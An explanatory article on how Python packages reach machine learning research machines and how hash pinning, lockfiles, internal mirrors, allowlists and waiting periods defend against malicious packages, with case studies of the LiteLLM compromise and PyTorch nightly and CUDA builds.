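# Package allowlists, internal mirrors and hash pinning in machine learning research

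## How a Python package reaches a research machine

Organisations use package allowlists, internal mirrors and hash pinning to control which public Python code reaches their computers. Python is the main programming language of machine learning, and most Python programs use packages, which are bundles of code that other people have published for reuse. Most packages come from the Python Package Index (PyPI), a public server where any developer can publish. Package code normally runs with all the permissions of the person who installed it, so a malicious package can read whatever that person can read. On a research machine, that may include cloud keys and the weights of a trained model, which are the numbers that store what the model learned in training.

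Advice on the problem repeatedly recommends the same few controls. Under hash pinning, the installer accepts a file only if its digest, a short fingerprint computed from the file's contents, matches one recorded earlier. A lockfile is a generated record of the exact version, and usually the digest, of every package in an environment. An internal mirror is an organisation's own package server; if it fetches a package from the public index on first request and then keeps it, engineers call it a caching proxy. An allowlist names the packages or versions that staff may install, and requests for anything else wait in an approval queue. A waiting period, often called a cooldown, is the minimum age a release must reach before anyone can install it. All of these controls act somewhere between the typed command and the running code, and most of their weaknesses come from where they act.

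### One command, step by step

Suppose a researcher types `pip install tea`. Python's standard installer is pip, and tea is an imaginary package that pip's *Dependency Resolution* page uses as an example. The researcher asked for tea, so it is a direct dependency. But tea needs spoon, cup and hot-water, which may need other packages in turn. All of these are transitive dependencies, which are installed because another package needs them. Gamage, Tiwari and colleagues (2025), in *The Design Space of Lockfiles Across Package Managers*, observe that the resulting trees are often large, and most of a tree consists of packages the user never named. An attacker can exploit this by putting malicious code in a dependency. *Cutting the Gordian Knot* (2026) tested a detector on 2,363 malicious PyPI packages. The detector missed 19, eight of which contained no malicious code themselves but imported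 a dependency that did.

pip begins with a request to a package index, a server that lists packages and serves their files. The Python Packaging User Guide's *Simple repository API* fixes the form of the reply. For each file the index returns a name, a download address and a set of digests. It may add the upload time, a mark that the file has been "yanked" (withdrawn, so that installers should normally pass over it) and a link to a provenance attestation, a signed statement of which source repository and build process produced the file. Several controls depend on these fields, and the optional ones can be missing: an installer cannot work out a release's age from an index that omits upload times. The request is also the earliest place to intervene. An organisation can direct pip to its internal mirror instead of PyPI, and the mirror can decline to serve a package that is not on the allowlist.

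In the next step, resolution, pip chooses one version of every package it needs. Version constraints narrow the choice. For example, `spoon==2.27.0` permits only that version, while `cup>=1.6.0` permits that version and everything later. According to pip's install documentation, pip picks the latest version that satisfies the constraints, so it chooses a release uploaded five minutes ago over an older one that thousands of people have used for a year. pip skips pre-releases and development versions unless the user asks for them, which matters for nightly builds, the automatic daily builds of a project's newest code. If the user has configured several indexes, pip searches all of them and gives none priority. A waiting period changes this step by removing young releases from the candidates, and a lockfile replaces the choice with one made earlier.

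An installer can run third-party code during resolution, while it is still choosing which package versions to install. A wheel is a pre-built file that the installer only has to unpack, while a source distribution must be built first. According to pip's *More on Dependency Resolution*, pip has to build a source distribution to find out what it depends on. When two choices conflict, pip backtracks, discarding one and trying another version. In the document's tea example, pip's log shows it going through eleven versions of the package cup. Those were wheels, so no build code ran. Had they been source distributions, pip could have run build code from several versions it never installed, even with its dry-run option, which resolves without installing.

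pip downloads candidates as resolution proceeds, and each download gives a control something to check. By default pip compares the file with a digest that the index itself supplied. That catches a corrupted download but not a tampered index, as pip's *Secure installs* page warns; hash pinning uses a digest stored locally instead. A check of the provenance attestation would also belong at this point, before anything from the file runs.

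If pip has chosen a source distribution, it next has to build the package. According to pip's *Build System Interface*, pip creates a temporary environment, installs the package's build dependencies into it, and then calls a "build backend", a library that the package's author selected, to generate the metadata and a wheel. pip's documentation calls this environment isolated, meaning that the build's packages stay apart from the user's packages. The environment is not a sandbox, so build code can still read the user's files and open network connections. The build dependencies may themselves be malicious, and the backend can add more of them during the build. The option `--only-binary :all:` makes pip refuse all source distributions. This prevents attacks through the build step, but it also means pip cannot install packages published only as source.

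Unpacking a wheel copies files into place without running them, but code from the package can run the next time Python starts. At startup, Python reads configuration files ending in `.pth` from the directory of installed packages and executes any line in them that begins with `import`. Python's *site* documentation notes that this happens whether or not the program is going to use the package. *PEP 829* (Warsaw, 2026) proposed phasing out these lines in favour of files ending in `.start`, which name a function to call, and Python 3.15 adopted the change. This makes startup code easier to find and audit, but it does not stop a malicious package from running code at startup. The Python Steering Council, which accepted the proposal in its discussion thread, asked for the text to acknowledge this limitation. Starting Python with the `-S` option suppresses the mechanism, but it also leaves installed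 packages off Python's search path, which makes it impractical for research.

The last point is the first import, when a program loads the package to use it and code starts to run. *Python Import as an Execution Boundary* (Chen and Li, 2026) lists several kinds of code that execute before the program has called any function from the package, including module-level statements, package initialisers, further imports and the start-up routines of compiled extensions. The paper covers software that was not written to do harm, yet of 20 published vulnerabilities that took effect during this initialisation, 14 allowed an attacker to execute arbitrary code. A malicious package can run harmful code at import without relying on a vulnerability.

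So far, malware authors seem to have preferred to run their code when a package is built. *Unveiling Malicious Logic* (2025), a study of 370 Python packages, counted 155 instances of malicious code at the top of `setup.py`, the traditional build script, and 25 that ran on import. These counts suggest that refusing source distributions would block much of this code, though an attacker can easily move the payload elsewhere. Two malicious releases of LiteLLM, a library for calling language models, needed no build step in March 2026. The developer Simon Willison (2026), in *Malicious litellm_init.pth in litellm 1.82.8*, pointed out that version 1.82.7 took effect only on import, whereas 1.82.8 carried a `.pth` file. FutureSearch (2026) likewise described the second release as running at every Python start. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) states more loosely that the malware ran on install, a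 difference that matters considerably when working out which machines to clean.

### Four ways malicious code arrives

An attacker still has to get a person or an installer to choose the malicious package. In typosquatting, the attacker registers a name close to a popular one and waits for someone to mistype or misread the popular name. In dependency confusion, the attacker publishes a package on a public index under the name of a package that was meant to come from another index, and the installer picks the public copy. In a hijacked release, the attacker takes over the account, access token or release process of a genuine project and publishes a malicious version under its real name. In the newest method, a language model recommends a plausible package that does not exist, and the attacker registers the invented name so that people who follow the recommendation install the attacker's package.

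PyPI reports that most malware on the index still comes as new packages, either typosquats or packages that the attacker promotes in the hope that someone will install them. Developers create 700 to 800 new projects there each day, so nobody reads them all. With a typosquat or an invented name, a person or an allowlist may notice that the requested name is wrong. In dependency confusion, the name is right but the package comes from the wrong server. With a hijacked release, both the name and the server are right. In the LiteLLM case, FutureSearch did find that the project's GitHub repository had no tag or release for version 1.82.8, but an ordinary `pip install` does not check for that.

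The malware in the LiteLLM releases also collected credentials from the machines it reached. PyPI describes a cycle in which attackers use stolen publishing tokens to compromise more packages. For that reason alone, a researcher who maintains even a small open-source library is useful to them.

### What is different about machine learning research

A product team typically installs the same set of packages many times, so it can generate a lockfile, review changes to it, and treat a new dependency as an exception. Exploratory research often uses a changing set of packages and installs each one only a few times. The differences below affect every control, though they are differences of degree, and plenty of laboratory work resembles product engineering.

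Researchers often start a container or a rented GPU machine for one experiment and discard it afterwards. By default, pip keeps the installed version of a package, so repeating `pip install tea` on an old machine normally changes nothing. On a fresh machine without a lockfile, the same command resolves every dependency again and installs the newest releases available at that moment, so each experiment can be another exposure to whatever has just been published.

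Some researchers also need nightly builds because a fix or feature they depend on is not yet available elsewhere, and a waiting period excludes those builds. In GPU work, one version of a library may exist as several files for different hardware. PyTorch, a widely used machine learning framework, is the usual example. Astral's *Package indexes*, part of the manual for the alternative installer uv, shows a project that takes PyTorch from an index of CPU builds on Macs and from an index of builds for CUDA, Nvidia's GPU software, on every other platform. Both indexes are separate from PyPI. A control designed for one public index and one file per version does not fit this arrangement well.

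Obscure libraries, such as the code released alongside a paper, give an approver little to judge and have few other users who might report a problem. Even with LiteLLM, which has 15 to 20 million installs a week, 1 hour and 19 minutes passed between a malicious upload and the first report to PyPI. The exposure window, the time between a malicious release's publication and its removal, was 2 hours and 32 minutes. It could presumably be far longer for a library with two hundred users.

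A research machine may itself be a valuable target for attackers. Researchers need access to datasets, storage and computing clusters, so the keys to these are often stored in files or settings that any program they run can read. Some machines also have direct access to model weights. Product servers hold secrets too, but their operators can often limit each server to the few it needs. This is harder to do for a researcher who hasn't yet decided on the next experiment.

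How much work an approval queue creates depends on how often researchers install packages that are new to them. PyPI's figures for LiteLLM only hint at this. LiteLLM averages about 1,700 installs a minute, or roughly 258,000 over the exposure window, and the malicious versions were downloaded more than 119,000 times. PyPI concludes that 40 to 50% of installs were unpinned and took the latest version. The estimate assumes that traffic was average that day, and it covers all users of the package, including automated systems. It shows how common it is to install the latest version, but not how often a researcher or laboratory adds unfamiliar packages.

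### Where the controls act

Chen and Li distinguish selection, which determines which file will satisfy a request, from activation, when that file's code executes. The controls in the table all either restrict which file is selected or prevent a build. Once pip has unpacked a wheel, none of them limits what its code does when the interpreter starts or imports it.

| Control | Install step | What happens there |
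|---|---|---|
| Internal mirror or caching proxy | Request and download | The organisation's server answers in place of the public index and supplies the files |
| Allowlist with approval queue | Request, or resolution if the list covers versions | The mirror or installer refuses anything not yet approved |
| Waiting period | Resolution | The installer or mirror leaves out releases below the minimum age |
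| Lockfile | Resolution | Recorded versions replace a fresh choice |
| Hash pinning | After download, before build or unpacking | The installer rejects a file whose digest differs from the recorded one |
| Provenance check | After download, before build or unpacking | A verifier compares the file's signed origin with the expected one |
| Wheels only | Resolution and build | The installer ignores source distributions, so no build code runs |

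## Hash pinning and lockfiles

Hash pinning and lockfiles both hold an environment to files that somebody chose earlier. Neither requires anyone to check that those files are safe.

### pip's hash-checking mode

pip has had a hash-checking mode since version 8.0. The user writes a requirements file, a plain list of packages for pip to install, and gives each package an exact version and at least one digest. For an imaginary environment in which tea needs only cup, the file could look like this, with the digests cut short:

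```
tea==1.0 --hash=sha256:9f2c...
cup==3.0 --hash=sha256:41ab...
```

If the digest of a downloaded file is not on the list, pip stops before it builds or unpacks the file. A package often needs several digests, because its wheels for Linux and macOS are different files. pip recommends the SHA-256 algorithm and rejects older ones such as MD5 and SHA-1, for which researchers have constructed different files with the same digest. (For historical reasons, pip still accepts an MD5 digest if it forms part of a download address.)

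A single digest anywhere in the requirements file turns on pip's hash-checking mode for the whole installation. Every package then needs a digest, including transitive dependencies. If tea depends on cup but the file lists only tea, pip reports an error instead of fetching cup unchecked. According to pip's documentation, this is because an attacker could insert malicious code through any package that lacks a digest. The mode also requires exact versions, for a more practical reason. With `cup>=1.6.0`, pip would choose the newest release, so the installation would fail when a new one came out because its digest would not yet be in the file.

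The index's own digests can't be relied on to detect tampering, because anyone who can replace a file on the server can probably replace the digest beside it. Digests stored locally are safer, but they are only as trustworthy as the files they were computed from. Pip's documentation suggests running pip with `--require-hashes` and copying the digests it prints as a convenient way to start a list, but those digests describe the files the server sent at the time, which may already have been altered.

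A source distribution's digest covers the source archive but not the build dependencies that pip downloads to build it. Refusing source distributions, which the documentation also recommends, closes this gap. Teams that need to build from source have to pin their build tools separately. According to the *Announcement* (2026) of pip 26.2 by the Python Packaging Authority (PyPA), which maintains pip, ordinary constraints files, which limit the versions pip may choose, no longer affect the temporary build environment. A team that relied on one now needs the `--build-constraint` option. pip also keeps the wheels it builds, and when it reuses one in hash-checking mode, it checks the recorded digest of the original source archive, not the contents of the built wheel.

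The all-or-nothing rule fits research code badly. Researchers often install their own project from a working directory, or a colleague's from a Git repository, and neither is a fixed archive with a digest. In the forum thread *Some way to pass "--hash" on the CLI*, a developer described writing a custom install command that computes a digest for each local file and adds it to a requirements file before calling pip. Version 26.2 of pip added an official option, `--no-require-hashes`, to check digests only where the file supplies them. With this option, however, pip no longer reports an error if somebody forgets to list a transitive dependency. uv's pip-style commands behave this way by default, so a team that switches from pip to uv needs to pass `--require-hashes` to restore the stricter rule. For local code, it is safer to install all the third-party packages with digests first, and then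 install the project itself with `--no-deps`, which stops pip from fetching anything else.

Temporary exceptions to hash checking can last for years. Mozilla added a switch to its build system to turn off the check because some automated jobs used a version of pip too old to support it. A Mozilla developer, ahal, asked in the ticket *Remove ability to disable hash checking mode in virtualenv.install_pip_requirements* for the switch to be removed once every job had a newer pip, but the ticket was still open eight years later.

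### What a lockfile records

uv writes a file called `uv.lock`. For each package it records the exact version, the index it came from, its dependencies, and the address, size and digest of each available file. One `uv.lock` covers several operating systems and Python versions, so a researcher with a Mac and a Linux GPU server can use the same file on both. uv keeps to the recorded versions when newer ones appear, until the user asks for an upgrade. If someone edits the project's list of direct dependencies, uv normally updates the lockfile to match; with the `--locked` option it stops with an error instead.

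`uv.lock` is specific to uv, and other Python tools had their own formats. *PEP 751* (Cannon, 2024) proposed a common format, `pylock.toml`, which became a standard on 31 March 2025. PyPA's *pylock.toml Specification* requires at least one digest for every wheel and source archive. A tool may also record the file's size, its upload time, the index, and the identity behind any provenance attestation, meaning the repository and automated workflow that published the file. The format requires an exact commit for code from Git, but it records only a path for a local directory, so it does not pin the directory's contents.

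An installer reading `pylock.toml` does not resolve dependencies. It selects the entries that apply to the machine, picks a suitable wheel from those listed, downloads it, and checks its size and digests. If the recorded address no longer works, the installer may look for the same wheel elsewhere, but the specification does not allow it to pick a different wheel based on what the server now offers. The installation steps do not include verifying the attestation, even where the lockfile records an identity. The recorded identity is mainly useful to reviewers, who could notice that a package's new release came from a different workflow than the old one. Many packages have no recorded identity to compare. In the specification's example, attrs has one, but cattrs and NumPy do not.

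Installers only partly supported the standard in 2026. *Help me shake out pip-lock*, written by a pip-tools developer, reports that pip 26.1 could write a `pylock.toml` file and install from one, but that both features were labelled experimental. uv could export its lockfile to the format and install from it. Pipenv's *PEP 751 pylock.toml Support* describes commands to generate and validate the file. PDM, another Python project manager, could write the file and install from it.

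pip's version has a limitation that matters for GPU work. pip's documentation guarantees the generated lockfile only for the Python version and platform on which the user created it. A lockfile that a researcher makes on a laptop may therefore be useless on the cluster. The pip-tools developer was building a command to produce cross-platform files from the same kinds of input, and was still asking for testers.

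These files get long quickly. Willison (2026) asked pip 26.1 to lock two packages, Datasette and LLM, and got a `pylock.toml` of 519 lines.

### An environment locked on Monday

Suppose a researcher locks the tea environment on Monday. The lockfile records tea 1.0 and cup 3.0, with the digests of their files. Both packages are harmless, and cup 3.0 came out the previous Friday. On Tuesday an attacker steals the token that cup's maintainer uses to publish releases.

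The attacker first tries to replace the cup 3.0 wheel with a malicious one. On PyPI this fails whether or not the researcher has a lockfile. Stufft (2015), in *Closing the Delete File + Re-upload File Loophole*, announced that PyPI would no longer let anyone reuse a file name, even after deleting the file, and PyPI's *Common questions* confirms that nobody can upload a deleted file again. To swap the wheel, the attacker would have to control another server that the researcher installs from, such as an internal mirror or a second index. An exact version number gives no protection there, because the malicious wheel has the same name and version as the real one. A digest in the lockfile does protect the researcher, because pip computes a different digest for the malicious wheel and refuses to install it.

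Hash mismatches can have harmless causes. In a discussion on pip's issue tracker, one participant mentioned reports from people installing Certbot, a web certificate tool, on Raspberry Pi computers. pip had picked up wheels from an additional index, and their digests did not match the recorded ones. Nightly builds can cause similar failures when files vanish or differ between indexes. After several harmless mismatches, someone may respond to the next one by regenerating the lockfile. If that mismatch came from an attack, the new lockfile would record the attacker's digest as correct.

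Next, the attacker publishes a malicious cup 3.1. The lockfile names cup 3.0, so pip doesn't install the new release. Pinning cup to an exact version would be enough to prevent this, even without a digest. If the researcher had pinned only tea, the direct dependency, pip would install the newest version of cup that tea allows, which is now the malicious one.

The attacker can also add a file to the existing cup 3.0 release. A release is a set of files, and maintainers sometimes add wheels after the first upload, for example to support a new Python version. If cup 3.0 has only a source distribution, the attacker can upload a malicious wheel, which pip normally selects over the source distribution. Anyone who pinned `cup==3.0` without a digest would install it.

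Digests keep the researcher safe, although pip used to handle this situation clumsily. *Hash-checking mode breaks after new distributions are added* (di, 2018) describes how pip would select the new file and abort the installation because its digest was not listed, even though an acceptable file was still available. Since a change in 2019, pip has preferred files whose digests the user has listed. It selects them using the digests that the index supplies, so it must still compute and check the digest of the downloaded file. Otherwise, a malicious index could attach the expected digest to a harmful file.

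PyPI has since restricted this method. Under a change merged on 8 July 2026, it refuses new files for any release more than 14 days old, according to its *Releases now reject new files after 14 days* (2026). PyPI knew of no attacker who had used the method but saw no technical reason why one couldn't. Some projects had relied on late uploads, but among the 15,000 most popular packages, only 56 had added a wheel for Python 3.14 more than 14 days after the release. In the forum thread *Restricting "open ended" releases on PyPI?*, a supporter argued that the change would make attacks easier to clean up and protect people who pin versions without digests. The change does not help in the tea example, because cup 3.0 is only four days old on Tuesday and will accept new files for another ten days.

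On Thursday a colleague rents a GPU machine, copies the researcher's script but not the lockfile, and runs `pip install tea`. The lockfile pinned versions only on the first machine, so pip resolves everything again and installs cup 3.1. This is likely the most common failure in research, since it takes no attacker skill and the colleague sees no error message.

If the attacker had instead stolen the token on Sunday and cup 3.0 had been malicious from the start, the locking tool would have recorded the malicious file's digest on Monday. Everyone who installed from the lockfile would then have got the malware, because the file would have passed the hash check. If PyPI later removed the release, new installations from PyPI would fail, but a mirror that kept a copy could go on serving it, and the digest would still match. A matching digest proves only that the file is the same one somebody locked,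 so anyone who relies on the lockfile is trusting that the file was safe when it was locked.

Locking still reduces the risk because dependencies are resolved less often. A team that refreshes its lockfile once in a 30-day month, at a random hour, has about a 1 in 280 chance of doing so during an exposure window as long as LiteLLM's 2 hours and 32 minutes. A team whose jobs resolve dependencies every hour, day and night, is certain to do so at least twice during a window of that length.

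### Pinning only the direct dependencies

Many projects pin only their direct dependencies and let the installer choose versions of the rest. He, Vasilescu and Kästner (2025), in *Pinning Is Futile*, tested the effect of this practice in npm, the main package system for JavaScript. They took 10,000 npm packages and 10,000 GitHub repositories that use npm, and reconstructed the dependencies each would have received at five dates between September 2022 and September 2023. They then did the same with every direct dependency pinned to an exact version. They measured exposure by counting the "floating" links in the dependency graph, which accept a range of versions and so could bring in a malicious update automatically.

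Pinning reduced the median number of floating links only from 65 to 60, and the mean from 432 to 428. Most packages in a typical graph are transitive dependencies, whose authors decide which versions of their own dependencies to accept.

The effect also depended on size. In the fitted model, pinning changes the logarithm of the number of floating links (plus one) by

−0.519 + 0.084 × ln(n),

where n is the number of packages in the graph. For a graph of 50 packages this comes to a reduction of about 17%. The benefit shrinks as the graph grows and disappears at 498 packages. Above that, pinning the direct dependencies increases the number of floating links, and 26% of the GitHub repositories were in this range. The increase is modest, though: about 6% for a graph of 1,000 packages.

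The reversal comes from how npm handles version conflicts. If tea requires exactly cup 3.0 and another package, biscuit, requires exactly cup 3.1, npm can install both versions of cup. Each version may have its own dependencies, with their own floating links. More pins mean fewer chances for packages to share one copy, so the dependency graph grows.

The evidence that direct pinning is nearly useless in npm seems stronger than the evidence that it does harm. The analysis by He and colleagues counts links, and two links may lead to the same package. A project that contains the package cup twice is not twice as exposed to an attacker who takes over cup, although the second copy may accept a malicious release that the first would not. The model also assumes that all packages are equally likely targets.

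Python installs only one version of each package in an environment, so the 498-package threshold and the 26% figure do not apply to it. Pip would report a conflict between tea and biscuit and install neither. In such systems, He et al. expect direct pinning to reduce exposure only marginally, without the reversal, and to make conflicts much more burdensome. Direct pinning is weak in Python for the same basic reason, since PyPI packages also mostly accept ranges of versions. The remedy they recommend for applications also applies, which is to commit a lockfile covering the whole dependency graph to the project's repository. In their sample, 44% of GitHub repositories did so.

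He and colleagues also simulated attacks on npm's 1,000 most influential packages and found that an average attack would reach 1.93% of all npm downloads. They then tested how much this risk would fall if the maintainers of a few important packages pinned their dependencies, reviewed every update and passed on only the good ones to their users. With npm's existing mechanism, which lets a package pin only its direct dependencies, 20 such packages reduced the risk by 12% and 100 reduced it by 30%. With a hypothetical mechanism that let a package impose its entire pinned dependency graph on its users, the reductions were 51% and 76%. These figures are optimistic because the simulated maintainers review updates instantly and never miss malware.

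If PyTorch and another large Python library each required exact versions of all their dependencies, they would soon require different versions of NumPy, and nobody could install both together. A laboratory can pin exact versions on a smaller scale by having one person maintain a lockfile for the packages that most of its projects share. This works until an experiment needs a different version of one of those packages.

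### Who commits lockfiles, and who reads them

A lockfile protects a researcher's collaborators only if they have a copy. Gamage and colleagues examined lockfiles in seven package managers: npm and pnpm for JavaScript, Cargo for Rust, Gradle for Java, Go's built-in tools, and Poetry and Pipenv for Python. They checked 4,859 active GitHub projects, each with at least 42 stars, 10 contributors and 300 commits, and found that 81% had committed a lockfile. The share was 99.7% among Go projects but only 0.9% among Gradle projects. Gradle was the only one of the seven package managers that did not generate a lockfile by default.

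| Python tool | Projects | Lockfile within six months of creation | Lockfile by March 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poetry | 314 | 49.3% | 83.8% |
| Pipenv | 29 | 55.2% | 86.2% |

These high rates are weak evidence about Python as a whole. The sample leaves out projects that use uv or only a pip requirements file, while people who use Poetry or Pipenv have chosen a tool that writes a lockfile by default. The thresholds also exclude small and short-lived projects, which presumably include most research code. Even in this sample, about half the projects had no lockfile in their first six months, and many research projects don't last much longer than that.

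Committing a lockfile does not guarantee that anyone installs from it, so two groups with identical lockfiles can have quite different protection. Poetry uses the lockfile by default and stops if it conflicts with the project's declared dependencies. Pipenv's ordinary install command may resolve new versions and silently rewrite the lockfile, unless the user adds `--deploy` or runs `pipenv sync`.

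Gamage and colleagues also interviewed 15 developers, nine of whom committed lockfiles. Six of the nine gave repeatable builds as their main reason. All the developers trusted the package manager to check the digests, and none looked at them during code review, which is reasonable because a person learns nothing from reading a digest. But several said they hardly reviewed lockfiles at all. One Poetry user found the changes annoying to read and got little from them, and another was much more likely to review the short list of direct dependencies.

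An attacker can exploit this habit by proposing a change to the lockfile. Gamage and colleagues cite a known technique in which the attacker adds a second entry for a package, pointing to a modified file and giving that file's correct digest. The malicious file then passes the installer's check. Two Rust developers had a good defence. When a contributor changed the dependencies, they made the same change on their own machines, generated a new lockfile and compared it with the contributor's.

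Four of the six developers who did not commit lockfiles said this was because they maintained libraries. A library's lockfile has no effect on people who install the library, and one developer thought it would create a false sense of security. Gamage and colleagues recommend that library authors commit a lockfile anyway and run their tests both with and without it. The lockfile still protects the author's own machine, which may hold a publishing token that an attacker wants.

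Neither study reports machine learning code separately or examines notebooks, the interactive documents in which researchers do much of their exploratory work. PyPI's estimate of unpinned LiteLLM installs does not separate out researchers. Notebooks may do worse than the repositories in these samples, because a standard notebook file records the programming language and its version but has no standard field for the installed packages. Researchers often put `pip install tea` in the first cell, which on a new machine has the same effect as the colleague's command on Thursday.

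### What pinning costs

A lockfile blocks good updates as well as bad ones. In the npm simulation, where nobody updated anything by hand for a year, pinning direct dependencies raised the average number of packages with known vulnerabilities from 2.13 to 2.70 per project, and the average number of outdated direct dependencies from 5.96 to 8.78. Locking the entire graph would presumably delay more fixes, since transitive dependencies would stop updating too. How much a delayed fix matters depends on the machine. A known flaw in a library that parses web requests is urgent on a public server and may be irrelevant in an offline training job, whereas a malicious package can steal credentials from either.

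pip's handling of yanked releases adds to the delay. A maintainer may yank a release because of a serious flaw, but pip will go on installing it wherever a requirements file pins that exact version with `==`. Poetry handled this differently, according to one of the developers Gamage and colleagues interviewed: it reported an error and made the team choose another version. That is inconvenient on the morning of an experiment, but at least somebody finds out.

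Most of the developers used automated services such as Dependabot and Renovate, which propose updates and rewrite the lockfile. Some still worried about delays while proposed updates waited for approval. One Poetry user ran updates only when he had time and energy to deal with whatever broke. A research group has more of this work because each project may have its own environment, and nobody may feel responsible for the older ones.

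Refreshing the lockfile also means trusting a new set of files. A refresh can replace dozens of packages at once, and the reviewer sees hundreds of changed lines but none of the packages' code. Updating one package at a time makes the review easier, and using only releases that have been public for a while gives other people time to find any malware first. An urgent security fix leaves less time for either precaution.

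## Nightly builds and GPU packages

A lockfile records which files to install, but someone else usually hosts those files. This causes little trouble on PyPI, because files seldom disappear and nobody can reuse a file name. PyTorch publishes many of its builds on its own servers, where files do disappear from the listings and a different file can replace an old one under the same name, most often among the newest builds.

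### One version, many builds

A wheel's file name has tags for the Python version, the binary interface, and the operating system and processor type, but not for the GPU. PyTorch compiles separate wheels for several versions of CUDA, for AMD and Intel GPUs, and for machines without a GPU. According to Astral's *Using uv with PyTorch*, these builds are distinguished by separate indexes and by a local version label, which is the part of a version number after a plus sign. For example, the CPU build of PyTorch 2.11.0 is `2.11.0+cpu`, and the build for CUDA 13.0 is `2.11.0+cu130`.

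PyPI carries only a default selection of PyTorch builds, which for version 2.11 were CPU builds for Windows and macOS and a CUDA 13.0 build for Linux. PyTorch announced the move to CUDA 13.0 in *Transitioning PyPI CUDA wheels to CUDA 13.0 as the stable (Release 2.11)* and left the 12.6 and 12.8 builds on its own server. A researcher who runs `pip install torch` on Linux can therefore get a different CUDA version after a routine upgrade. File size also makes it hard to put every build on PyPI. PyPI's default limits are 100 MiB per file and 10 GiB per project, according to *PEP 759*, whereas matteius (2023), a developer trying to speed up locking, put PyTorch's GPU wheels at about 1.5 GB each.

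Even with an exact version number, the build pip installs can depend on which index the user configured. Under Python's version rules, `torch==2.11.0` accepts both `2.11.0+cpu` and `2.11.0+cu130`. Many users find this confusing. *PEP 817* (Dekhtiar, Górny and colleagues, 2025) reports that on one day in December 2025, 552 of the 8,136 issues on uv's tracker (6.8%) contained the word "torch".

PyTorch's index also holds copies of the packages that PyTorch depends on. Dekhtiar and colleagues explain that the PyTorch team had to mirror all of them after an attack that exploited the split between indexes (the torchtriton attack of 2022). Users can now install everything from PyTorch's index without consulting PyPI, but many packages are on both indexes. Astral recommends marking the PyTorch index as `explicit` in uv, so that uv uses it only for packages the user has assigned to it and takes the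 rest from PyPI.

### Why researchers install nightlies

PyTorch keeps its nightly builds on a separate set of indexes, also divided by CUDA version. A nightly's version number contains the build date, as in `2.6.0.dev20241008+cu124`.

New hardware is one reason to use nightly builds. *Introducing CUDA 13.2 and Deprecating CUDA 12.8 (Release 2.12)* describes CUDA 13.2 nightlies that PyTorch offered before the release, with expanded support for Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs. Library authors could also use the nightlies to find incompatibilities early.

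Other researchers want a compiler feature or a fix that hasn't been released yet. Feature submissions for PyTorch 2.14 closed on 7 August, and the release was scheduled for 2 September (PyTorch, 2026). A new compiler feature merged in late August would normally have to wait for 2.15, but it could appear in a nightly build within a day or so.

Nightlies also help with debugging. In the 2021 forum thread *How do I Build and Install a Nightly Build*, a user suspected that one change to PyTorch had broken their code and wanted to install the nightly from just before that change. They could not find that build and asked whether PyTorch deleted old nightlies whenever a new version came out.

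### When a nightly leaves the listing

PyTorch removes old nightlies from its listings, though it may keep the files. In *How long are nightly whls available*, a user noticed in 2023 that the build from 2 June had disappeared. Someone replied that PyTorch removes nightlies from the index after 60 days, but that anyone who knows a wheel's URL can still download it, and linked to the line in `manage.py` that set the limit. By 2026 PyTorch was generating its listings with a newer script, `manage_v2.py`, and the limit may have changed. A laboratory can't rely on a nightly staying listed for 60 days, or on PyTorch keeping the files indefinitely.

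How much this matters depends on what the lockfile records. A pip requirements file normally gives a version and hashes but no URL, so pip has to find the file through the index. Once the nightly is no longer listed, pip reports that no matching version exists. `uv.lock` includes each file's URL, so uv can keep downloading a delisted nightly for as long as the server keeps it. But if the project's dependencies change, uv may have to resolve them again, and would then need the listing.

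The main wheel's address is not enough to install an old nightly. A later participant in the same thread needed the nightly from 5 July 2024, which was then at least 95 days old, and gave pip the wheel's address. That wheel required one exact build of pytorch-triton, PyTorch's packaged version of the GPU compiler Triton, but pip could find only version 0.0.1. The command named no PyTorch index, so pip was apparently searching PyPI. Adding the nightly index would have helped only if PyTorch still listed the matching pytorch-triton build there. A complete lockfile made in July would have recorded both files' addresses.

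### Different files with the same name

PyTorch's index duplicates packages from PyPI, so the two servers can offer different files under the same name and version. This has happened with triton, when a tool generating a lockfile had the digest of one copy, downloaded the other and stopped with an error. Removing the PyTorch index cleared the error, but someone who needs a particular CUDA build can't do that. Assigning each package to one index, as uv's `explicit` setting allows, is safer because the tool then gets each package from only one place.

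PyTorch stores wheels on both Amazon's S3 and Cloudflare's R2, and copies of the same wheel have sometimes differed. The maintainer atalman (2026) reported in *Add S3/R2 sync check tool* that this caused hash mismatch errors during installation, and gave a CUDA 12.9 build of PyTorch 2.9.0 as an example. The proposed tool downloads both copies, compares their digests and, if they differ, replaces the R2 copy with the S3 copy. The proposal was still open in May 2026. In these cases hash pinning works as intended, but the user cannot install the package and has no easy way to tell a synchronisation fault from an attack.

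A locked address also depends on the server it points to. According to PyTorch's *R2 Outage Toggle*, a set of instructions for maintainers, nightly listings normally link to R2 for torch, triton and several related packages. During an R2 outage, maintainers can regenerate the listings with links to S3. That helps new installations, but a `uv.lock` file written earlier still contains the R2 addresses.

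Release candidates are harder to lock than nightlies, which have dates in their names, because the name stays the same from one candidate to the next. PyTorch told testers of the first 2.14 candidate to install `torch==2.14.0` from a test index, and the final release has the same version number. When PyTorch replaces a candidate with a newer one, the hash in every existing lockfile becomes wrong. danieldk of Hugging Face uses Nix, a package manager that pins everything by hash, and keeps copies of release candidates in *pytorch-rc* for this reason.

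### Builds that PyTorch stops making

PyTorch sometimes stops publishing builds for a CUDA version. It removed CUDA 12.8 from its build system in April 2026, and PyTorch's *pypi torch 2.12.0* release notes told users of the `cu128` index to switch to `cu130` or `cu126`. Those who chose `cu126` soon had to switch again, because PyTorch's *Notice* (2026) said that CUDA 12.6 nightlies would end on 7 September and that 2.14 would be the last release with any CUDA 12 wheels.

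Some groups have no newer prebuilt package to switch to, because CUDA 13 does not support Nvidia's Maxwell, Pascal and Volta GPUs, and the 12.6 build was the only remaining one that did. The Volta generation includes the V100, which PyTorch describes as the most widely deployed of the affected hardware. Owners of these GPUs can stay on PyTorch 2.14 or compile later versions themselves. PyTorch still compiles one CUDA 12.6 configuration in its automated tests to catch changes that would break such builds.

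Changes outside PyTorch can also stop nightly builds. Its Linux builds depend on container images from a separate project, manylinux, which dropped the experimental free-threaded variant of Python 3.13 in May 2026. PyTorch's *Dropping Python 3.13t (free-threaded) support in nightlies* (2026) explains that PyTorch could then no longer produce nightlies for that variant.

Existing lockfiles do not break immediately when new builds stop. PyTorch promised to keep the 2.14 wheels for CUDA 12.6 available, so a project locked to that release should still install. A project locked to a CUDA 12.6 nightly is worse off, because once that nightly leaves the listing, there is no newer one to replace it.

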